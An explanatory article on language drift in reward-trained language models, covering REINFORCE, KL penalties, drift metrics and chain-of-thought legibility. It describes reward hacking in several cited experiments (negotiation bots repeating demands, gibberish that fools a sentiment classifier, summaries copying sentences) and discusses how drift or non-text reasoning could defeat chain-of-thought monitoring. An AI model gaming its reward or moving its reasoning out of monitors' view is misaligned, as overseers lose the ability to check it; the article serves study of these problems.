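# Preventing language drift in fine-tuned language models: re-running pretraining, grounding, masking and iterated learning

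## What language drift is and how fine-tuning causes it

Language drift is the loss of natural grammar, word meaning or usage in a language model's text while developers train the model to earn a reward. The model starts out writing ordinary English, or whatever language it learned from. As developers fine-tune it for a result, such as winning a game or pleasing a rater, its sentences gradually become ones no person would write. The reward usually keeps rising as this happens, so anyone who tracks only the reward will miss the drift.

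Linguists have studied drift in human languages since the early twentieth century. In *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) finds the same process in people and machines, with speakers adapting to each other and settling on new conventions. With machines, the speakers are often two programs, and the conversation includes no human who might be misunderstood. Brandizzi attributes machine drift to combining training that teaches a language from human examples with training that teaches a task by reward.

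### How reward training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of human writing, and an optimiser adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine the probabilities) to improve the predictions. The model writes fluently because it was trained to predict fluent text.

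Fine-tuning is any training after pretraining. When it uses a reward, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The initial model is the pretrained model before reward training begins. The reward is a number given to a finished text. It can come from a game (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), a program that checks the final answer, or, as with chat assistants, a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer.

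The simplest way to train on such a number is REINFORCE, a method from 1992. The policy writes a text, the text earns a reward *R*, and the optimiser compares *R* with a baseline *b*, typically the average reward of recent texts. If *R* beats the baseline, every token in the text becomes a little more probable in its context; if *R* falls short, a little less. Averaged over many texts, these nudges follow the slope of the expected reward *J*:

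$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})\Big]$$

Here θ is the weights, π is the policy, *x* is the prompt and *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*. In this basic form, the same *R* multiplies every term, so the word that led to success in the game and the article before it get the same credit.

Much later work uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes several updates from each batch of texts and removes the gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio. This keeps single updates from overshooting but gives little protection against drift, because PPO measures the ratio against the policy that generated the current batch. That policy changes from batch to batch, so many small steps can add up to a large change from the initial model.

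### Why the reward does not hold the language in place

Suppose a policy can phrase the same request in two ways, one natural and one not, and picks the natural wording with probability *p*. If both wordings earn the reward *r*, the expected reward is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*r* = *r*, whatever *p* is. A policy that writes natural English 99% of the time earns the same expected reward as one that writes it 1% of the time, so training on this reward does not preserve natural English. In practice *p* drifts, because each update depends on which wordings the policy happened to sample, and because updates from other sentences change the same weights.

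If the unnatural wording earns slightly more, *r* + δ, the expected reward becomes *r* + δ(1 − *p*), which rises as *p* falls and is highest at *p* = 0. Even a tiny δ is enough to cause this change, since its size only affects how long the change takes. If the policy stores its preference as log-odds, the slope towards the unnatural wording is δ*p*(1 − *p*). This slope is small while that wording is rare, and about 25 times larger at *p* = 0.5 than at *p* = 0.99. A short training run may therefore look safe even though drift would appear in a longer one.

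This is a toy calculation, but Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) give the same diagnosis for real models in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They write that agents that train only to complete a task "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure". Their example of lost grammar is "is it a cat?" turning into "is cat?", which they credit to Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*. The phrase "is cat?" does not appear in that paper, and the cat question among its printed samples is the grammatical "Is it a cat ?". Other samples do contain similar errors: "Is a glove ?", "Is an umbrella ?" and "Is it girl in white ?".

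Those questions come from GuessWhat?!, a game in which a questioner asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden object in a photograph. Strub and colleagues used human games to train a question generator, an answerer, and a guesser that picks the object. They then froze the answerer and the guesser and trained the question generator with REINFORCE, giving it a reward of 1 if the guesser picked the right object and 0 otherwise. The task score on new pictures rose from 45.0% to 62.0%, but the number of distinct words in the questions fell from 2,893 to 1,194. The questions averaged 4.0 tokens, compared with 7.1 for the initial model. These lengths are not quite comparable, because the 7.1 figure comes from searching for the most probable question rather than from sampling.

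A likely reason for the missing words is that the answerer never saw the photograph and worked from the question and the object's category and position. A word like "glove" could therefore change its answer, but "it" probably could not. Strub and colleagues noticed that the trained questioner favoured questions about object categories and simple positions, which this answerer would probably get right. It is debatable how much of the clipping counts as drift, since human players of the same game also wrote things like "First cow near us?".

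### When the listener learns too

The frozen listeners in that experiment limited drift because they had learned English from people, so a question too far from human usage would tend to get a bad answer and lose the game. Training the listener as well weakens this constraint. If an odd phrase happens to precede a win, the speaker becomes more likely to use it, and the listener learns what the speaker tends to mean by it. Over enough rounds, the two can develop a code of their own.

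Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017) ran a similar comparison on GuessWhat?! in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, varying which of the three models learned. They also asked people to rank the questions that five versions of the system produced.

| Models in training | Games won | Average rank of the questions (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner only | 58.2% | 1.71 |
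| Questioner and answerer | 65.1% | 1.97 |
| Questioner and guesser | 63.1% | 2.71 |
| All three | 82.9% | 4.98 |
| All three, with repetitive questions removed before the guesser reads them | 81.3% | 3.53 |

People win 84.4% of games. The system with all three models in training came close to that, but people ranked its questions last almost every time. A typical question was "is it in front left front left front left?". The answerer began replying "n/a" where a person would have said yes or no, and human judges agreed with only 59% of its answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect the guesser, which trained on the generated conversations and so came to accept shifted language and reward it "over-generously". The last row of the table is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Keeping the worst questions away from the guesser improved the language, though the system won slightly fewer games.

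The most famous case of drift is a pair of negotiating programs at Facebook, though retellings claim more than the paper reports. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each person, neither could see the other's values, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small network to imitate these people, then trained it further with REINFORCE against a frozen copy of the imitator. They froze the copy because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The paper doesn't discuss the divergence further or include any examples of gibberish.

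Lewis's talk slides, *Deal of No Deal*, show one program writing "balls have zero to me to me to me" and so on to the end of the line, and the other replying with similar gibberish. Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal*, describes the agents as developing "their own language for negotiating". That description is generous, because neither source gives any evidence that the repeated words carried a meaning.

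Lewis's slides also list two remedies: freezing one model and mixing in updates on human dialogues. The published system used both, with one supervised update after every four reinforcement updates. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues add that the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Few of the people who negotiated with the programs seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine.

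### Reward hacking, forgetting and the alignment tax

Researchers often use the same name for language drift and several related problems. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gains reward while getting worse elsewhere, and calls this "reward hacking, alignment tax, or language drift", as if the terms were interchangeable. One remedy may well help with all of these problems, but a model can have one without the others.

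The questioner that asked "Is a glove ?" had drifted without cheating the reward or losing the grammar. It went on to win that game by finding the right object, as its designers wanted, and it had opened the same game with "Is it a person ?".

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The negotiation models of Lewis and colleagues did this in good English. They rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the frozen imitator but failed on people. Reward training raised the average score against the imitator from 5.4 to 7.1, but against humans it lowered the score from 4.7 to 4.3 and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 76.5% to 67.3%. In one dialogue on Lewis's slides, the model repeats "I will take the balls and hat" four times, and the human gives up. A version that also planned ahead would open a message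 with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. This behavior falls between reward hacking and language drift, since the sentences are fluent but "deal" no longer signals agreement.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill because new training overwrites the weights that carried it. It can happen without any reward. Suppose a model that translates both French and German into English is trained further on human translations from French only. Its translations from German may get much worse while its English stays natural. Lu and colleagues and Noukhovitch and colleagues both suggest viewing drift as related to forgetting, with the language as the skill at risk. That view helps explain why training on old data again reduces drift, but it can't be the full explanation, because an unnatural wording that gets more reward will spread even in a model that hasn't forgotten the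 natural one.

The alignment tax is the drop in benchmark scores that can follow training on human preferences. If developers train an assistant to refer medical questions to a doctor, it will do worse on a medical exam, even though its prose is fine, its knowledge may be intact, and it is behaving as they intended.

### Why drift matters for reasoning models

In 2017, drift produced a chatbot that people could not talk to. It has more serious consequences in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, because developers inspect these steps for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of the company's layers of defence. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, calls preserving the ability to monitor the chain of thought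 "a core goal of the research program".

The way these models are trained could cause drift. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward typically depends on the final answer, and nothing supervises the written steps directly. Two chains of thought that reach the same answer therefore get the same reward, even if only one is readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained this way, mixed languages in its reasoning. A reader commenting on *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* quoted a line by an OpenAI model that leaves out small words: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The line looks a lot like "Is a glove ?", but it also looks like anyone's private notes, and one line isn't enough to tell whether reward training was the cause.

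OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports contrary evidence that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. However, the paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, which is different from whether the agent writes natural language. A model could drift into clipped notes that are still easy to monitor, or keep writing fluent prose that leaves out what the monitor needs.

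Reasoning can also become unreadable without language drift. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts fear that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra will set a precedent. A looped Transformer passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. If other companies take this further, models may stop reasoning in text entirely, and keeping their remaining text natural would not make that reasoning readable.

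The methods for preventing drift differ in what they change. Grounding in images changes the reward, as does the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model moves away from its initial version. Replaying pretraining data changes the training data, masking changes which tokens the model may use, iterated learning changes the training cycle, and resets change the weights.

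## Measuring drift

The negotiators' repeated "to me to me" was easy to spot, but most drift is less obvious. A training run also produces far more sentences than anyone could read, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. Every score misses some kinds of drift, and several also count harmless changes as drift.

### Three kinds of drift

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) used a picture game to sort drift into three kinds. A speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes. The speaker describes one of them, and both models earn a reward if the listener picks the right scene. Most of the speakers began as a captioning model trained on human captions.

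Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. After unconstrained reward training, one speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. To detect this kind of drift, Lazaridou and colleagues scored each message by summing the log-probabilities that a separate, text-only language model assigned to the message's tokens. The original captioning model averaged −8.63, while the speaker that repeated "camping" averaged −442.

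Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", which is good English, but it used "tree" to mean the ground. The text-only model can't detect this, so the researchers used a second language model, which also takes the target image as input, to measure how probable the message was given that image. People had already captioned these scenes, so the researchers could also count how many words, or three-word sequences, a message shared with the human captions.

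Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the model's partner understands and what a human would. It can occur even when every sentence is fluent and true. To show this, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker model choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was also true of the other scene. A human listener could only guess which scene was meant, but the model that had trained with the speaker picked correctly. The two models might have come to use the phrase to mean a yellow hat or a darker picture.

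The measure of pragmatic drift is the partner's success rate minus the human's. When only the part of the speaker that chose captions was learning, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the image-processing parts of both models were learning too, the partner reached 96% and people fell to 88%. The gap rose from −4 to +8 percentage points. The negative value shows that the measure also depends on how good the partner is at the game. A weak partner can hide real drift, so a gap of zero doesn't mean there is none. The measure also needs human players, which makes it the most expensive of the three.

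Lu and colleagues call the third kind "functional" drift and define it a little differently, as language that leads to unexpected actions. Their example is an agent that agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested, for each of nine speakers, whether the automatic scores could separate the messages people understood from those they didn't. Counting single words shared with human captions worked for six speakers, the text-only language model for three, and the language model conditioned on the image for none. This is probably because a message can describe the target perfectly without distinguishing it from the other scene, and none of these scores measures whether it does.

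### The translation game

A picture has many acceptable captions. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, wanted a test in which they could check each message against a known meaning, and they built one out of translation. One model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The two models first learn their jobs separately on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. They then train together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 images with captions in several languages, in three steps:

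1. The first model reads a French caption and writes an English one.
2. The second model reads this English. The log-probability it gives to the correct German caption is the first model's reward.
3. REINFORCE updates the first model, and ordinary supervised training on the German updates the second.

The researchers compare what the first model writes with the English captions in Multi30k, which they withhold from both models during this training. The quality of the first model's English gives the drift score, and the quality of the German gives the task score.

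For both they use BLEU, a standard score for translations. For each length *n* from one to four words, BLEU takes the share *p*ₙ of the output's *n*-word sequences that also appear in a human reference. It then combines the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big) \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. For one image, the human caption was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". A drifted model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". Six of these 13 words match, because BLEU counts "table" only once. Two of the 12 word pairs, one of the 11 triples and none of the 10 four-word sequences match. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so one sentence without a four-word match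 doesn't bring the score to zero. The second model still turned this into a fluent German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

BLEU can penalize good English. Lu and colleagues show a caption that a model wrote before any reward training, "a nice baby smiles at another child". The reference has "a cute baby is smiling at another child", so the model loses points for a good paraphrase. BLEU also falls when a model pads its messages, even if the rest is fine. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each English message at the length of the French sentence. Lu and colleagues' drifted model had an English BLEU of 23.4 with a length limit and 14.5 without one.

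Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the English score of every model they trained rose at first, probably because the models were adapting to captions after being trained on talks. A model could start drifting during this period without its score falling below its starting value.

### Likelihood under a separate language model

Lu and colleagues kept BLEU and added a measure for structural drift and one for semantic drift. For structure, they used a language model trained on captions from another image collection and computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the policy's English:

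$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and lower values mean more probable text. The score can be computed without a reference translation, so it works on tasks where nobody has written the right answer.

But probable text isn't necessarily good. A model that wrote "a man is standing in the street" for every picture would get an excellent NLL. Lee and colleagues saw a milder case when they added a language model's likelihood to the reward. The resulting policy wrote slightly more probable English than one that was also rewarded for matching the image, but it had drifted further as measured by BLEU. It overused common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in language models' training text and rare in captions. Likelihood was a weak check here because the policy was being trained to raise it.

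Lu and colleagues compared their measures with human judgement by asking 22 volunteers to choose the better of two English captions. The volunteers' choices matched the NLL when drift was severe, and they preferred the drifted model to the initial model in only 16% of comparisons. The match was weaker for small differences. A model trained with iterated learning had a better NLL than the initial model, 2.15 against 2.49, but the volunteers chose the initial model's English 59% of the time, a preference too small to be conclusive. When they could also see the French sentence, they chose the trained model's English 60% of the time, presumably because its translations were more accurate.

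Counting distinct words is an even less reliable check. In the GuessWhat?! experiment, the drifted questioner used far fewer distinct words than before. In the translation game, the unconstrained policy of Lee and colleagues used more, with 3,197 across the Multi30k development set compared with 2,867 before reward training. It used fewer distinct words per sentence, though, because it repeated itself so much.

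### Finding the right image

A fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. One of Lee and colleagues' drifted models wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child", though nothing in its training data linked the two words. A text-only language model would be unlikely to penalize this error, because a phrase like "a punk sitting on a rock" is fluent English.

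Lu and colleagues test for this with an image ranker, a separate model trained to match human captions with pictures. The ranker uses the policy's English to pick one image out of 20, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. It picked the right image 21.9% of the time with the initial model's captions and 9.7% of the time with the drifted model's.

The low starting point leaves only about 17 points between no drift and pure guessing, so the test is coarse. The score also depends on which words help tell pictures apart, so "woman violin" might find the right image as well as a full sentence would. Two of the trained models in the paper wrote "a woman playing a piece on his violin", and the wrong pronoun would probably have little effect on the ranking.

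### Film reviews and perplexity

The other standard test is closer to how developers train chat assistants. It belongs to GRUE, a set of language tasks that Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads the beginning of a film review from the website IMDB and writes the rest. A sentiment classifier scores the result, and more positive endings receive higher rewards. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' version, GPT-2 had 117 million parameters and had already trained on IMDB reviews, and the classifier's scores ran from 0 to 1.

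A review can continue in many ways, so there is no single right ending for BLEU to use. Researchers instead measure the policy's perplexity on real reviews. They give it text that people wrote, record the probability it assigns to each actual next token, and compute

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 32 means that the policy is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Small differences in perplexity add up over a whole text. If perplexity rises from 32 to 33.5, the loss per token rises by ln(33.5/32) ≈ 0.046 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Each human token becomes about 4.5% less probable on average, and a 100-token review becomes almost 100 times less probable. In the experiment of Noukhovitch and colleagues, perplexity rose from 32.45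 to 33.45 under ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, which is a loss increase of about 0.030 nats per token.

Perplexity on human text measures how well the policy predicts human writing, so it can miss problems in what the policy itself writes. A policy that produces gibberish in half its samples and otherwise writes exactly as before still gives every human review at least half its old probability. On 100-token reviews, this raises the loss by at most ln(2)/100 ≈ 0.007 nats per token, which takes perplexity from 32 to about 32.2. The NLL of the policy's own samples under a separate language model would reveal the gibberish.

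Real models can also do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the iterated-learning paper by the same group, measured both in the translation game. A model trained with iterated learning produced English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, but it was noticeably worse at predicting human translations than a model that had kept training on its pretraining data.

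The film-review test is also biased because real reviews include harsh ones, and a policy that has learned to be positive should assign those a lower probability. Some of the rise in perplexity therefore comes from the positive tone that the reward encourages, rather than from damage to the policy's English.

### KL from the initial model

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the policy with the initial model on text that the policy itself writes:

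$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy writes a text *y* for a prompt *x*, the policy and the reference model each compute its log-probability, and the average difference is the drift score, an estimate of the KL divergence. This takes little compute and needs no human-written references or extra judge. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer technical questions, they tracked KL during the run because measuring perplexity at every epoch would have taken too much compute.

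KL would catch the policy that writes gibberish half the time, because the initial model gives gibberish almost no probability. But KL counts every change, useful or not. Suppose the initial model ends half of its reviews on a positive note, and the policy learns to do so always, with the same wording as before. Each text it writes is now twice as probable as it was, so the KL is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per review, although the language hasn't changed. A policy that went from dropping articles like "the" in half of its texts to dropping them in all of them would have the same KL, so KL alone can't be used to distinguish the two changes.

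Testing a skill directly can help measure drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested their question-answering model on programming problems before and after PPO. Its perplexity on human answers rose only from 4.43 to 4.62, but the share of problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. The drop is evidence of forgetting more than of unnatural language, but it suggests that small changes in perplexity can matter.

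### Why one checkpoint is not enough

Papers often compare methods by their scores at the end of training. In the translation game of Noukhovitch and colleagues, replaying pretraining data ended with BLEU scores of 32.2 for German and 35.2 for English, while a KL penalty ended with 33.2 and 30.8. The better method depends on how much drift a developer will accept for one more BLEU point in German. The end of training is also an arbitrary point for comparison, because reward training doesn't converge and researchers usually stop it before the drift gets too bad. A method may have drifted little by then only because it learns slowly.

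Noukhovitch and colleagues extend an earlier idea by Ziegler and colleagues. They evaluate the model many times during training and plot its task score against its drift score. For each task score, they keep the least drift that the method achieved, which gives one curve per method. A developer should prefer a method whose curve shows less drift at every task score. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the task score the developer needs.

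Keeping only the best checkpoints overstates the performance of a method whose scores fluctuate, since some of its high scores will be luck. The curve's reliability also depends on the measures it plots. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured task performance with the same reward model they trained against, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward would look better than it was.

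A curve also can't show what happens after training stops. In their follow-up, Lu and colleagues found that replay protected the English in the translation game until about 150,000 steps, when the score collapsed. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained for 50,000 updates. The two groups used different models and training methods, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a shorter experiment could easily have missed the collapse.

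### Scoring the legibility of chains of thought

There is no reference text for how a model should reason, and reasoning traces are much longer than captions. Recent studies therefore use another language model to judge whether a person could follow the trace.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces for legibility from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (fully understandable). They used hard questions, including problems from the AIME mathematics contest, because a model may solve an easy question without needing its written steps. They graded only traces that led to correct answers, since models tend to write confusingly when a problem is too hard for them. A separate grade, coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

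To check the judge, they damaged good traces on purpose. They encoded some, rewrote others in an invented language, swapped words for nonsense while keeping the grammar, or changed language every few words. Legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. They then graded five reasoning models and repeated the exercise with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Legibility, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Legibility, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
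|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% |

These scores are high, and Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between models mostly negligible. But a fair number of traces can be flawed even when the average is near 100%. If each imperfect trace lost one point out of four, 97.3% would mean that about one Qwen3 trace in nine had a flaw, and 93.6% would mean about one in four. The second judge was meant to show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favours its own traces, but both judges are Gemini models, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they share.

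Legibility is also not quite the same as natural language. The judge decides whether a typical person could follow the trace, so notes like "Many details. Hard." could well get full marks despite the missing words, but a flawless German explanation of an English question scores 0. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they want a monitor to detect unexpected changes of language, such as DeepSeek-R1's occasional switches to Chinese. They tuned the judge's instructions on hand-made examples until its grades matched their own, so there is little evidence that it agrees with human readers. They warn that it may miss new kinds of illegible text, and they advise against using the score as a training target.

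*CLORE* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning more efficient, uses three models from different companies, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate what percentage of a mathematical solution is illegible or irrelevant. It averages their estimates to reduce the influence of any one judge. The average can't measure language drift on its own, because readable digressions raise it as well as gibberish.

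Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want AI companies to publish a legibility score for each new model. They first proposed measuring the share of reasoning tokens that a classifier recognises as human language, but have since switched to a graded score like that of Emmons and colleagues. The change makes sense, because "punk" would still count as human language if a model used it to mean "child". They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely largely on private evaluations and share no standard method, so outsiders can't easily compare one company's models with another's.

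Legible reasoning can still become harder to monitor, so a legibility score measures only part of the problem. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and that the model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

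## Penalties in the reward

Developers can use KL divergence to limit drift as well as measure it. They subtract it from the reward, so the policy receives less reward the further its probabilities move from those of the initial model. This KL penalty is the standard protection against drift and the usual baseline for judging other methods.

### How the penalty works

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters this way. It continued passages from books in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and it summarised news articles and Reddit posts. People picked the best of four texts, and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained the policy on the reward model's score *r* minus the penalty:

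$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the text, π_θ the policy and π₀ the initial model. The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of drift.

Developers compute the penalty the same way as the KL drift score, on texts the policy has just written, adding up each token's share. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 50% and the initial model gave it 5%. The log-probabilities differ by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so at β = 0.1 the token lowers the reward by 0.23 points. A token that the policy has made less likely adds a small bonus, but the expected penalty can't fall below zero.

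Splitting the logarithm in the penalty shows its two effects. The term β log π₀ rewards text to which the initial model assigns high probability, and the term −β log π_θ rewards variety. The language-model likelihood reward that Lee and colleagues tried had only the first term, which may be why their policy overused common tokens.

Ziegler and colleagues showed what happens without the penalty by training a policy on a sentiment classifier's score alone. The policy answered very different prompts with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. When rewarded for randomness, the policy still produced gibberish, though more varied, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

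### Setting β

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the two style tasks they adjusted it during training, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. They chose a target KL and changed β after each update:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

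β rises when the policy has drifted past the target and falls when it has drifted less. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so β needs about 35 updates to double.

The target KL divergence from the initial model was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for happy writing, on continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation was about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times more probable under the trained policy than under the initial model.

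*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a similar setup, with an adaptive KL penalty, for training a model to write in several styles at once. The researchers tried starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4, but the penalty alone was not enough for some runs. They discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because in their experience high values went with repetitive reward hacking.

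### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised reward has an exact optimum. For a given prompt, let *p* be any policy and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the expected penalised reward of *p* leaves

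$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The KL divergence in the second is zero when *p* equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies the initial model's probability for each text by e^(*r*/β), up to the common factor *Z*. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the initial model as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) takes its title from this reading.

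The penalty keeps the ratio between two wordings with the same reward as it was in the initial model, whereas nothing in the reward alone preserves that ratio.

If the unnatural wording earns more, the result depends on β. Suppose the initial model uses jargon 1% of the time, and jargon earns 1 point more than English. The odds of jargon start at 1 to 99, and the best policy multiplies them by e^(1/β):

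| β | Share of jargon under the best policy | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 nats |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 nats |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |

The penalty therefore discourages drift but doesn't forbid it. Writing only jargon incurs a penalty of β × ln 100, or 0.46 points at β = 0.1, which is well below the 1 point it gains. The switch to jargon is also fairly abrupt as β falls. Jargon reaches half of all texts at β ≈ 0.22, so a modest error in setting β can determine whether the policy writes a few odd sentences or little except jargon. The scale of the reward matters just as much, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the initial model's texts.

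The penalty equally limits changes that developers want. If the initial model uses a correct proof method 1% of the time, and that method earns the extra point, then β = 0.5 also limits its use to 6.9%.

Real training may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at different KL values for a small model by sampling many texts from the initial model and reweighting them by e^(*r*/β). After 2 million training texts, their policies still earned clearly less than this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. A policy that looks acceptable when training stops may therefore still be moving towards the jargon.

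### Natural text with the wrong content

A policy can stay close to natural language and still write text its developers don't want. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings while staying close to ordinary English. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it in response to every prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it finished.

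The summaries went wrong in a milder way. The policy trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the labellers were checking for copying because it was quick. Since people had written the copied sentences, no measure of naturalness would have flagged them.

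### Penalty or early stopping

Instead of using the penalty, a developer could stop training once the KL reaches some limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two approaches in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the quality of so many texts would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of texts, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then trained the policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

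The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve in the distance *d* = √KL from the initial model:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy, among other things. The score peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

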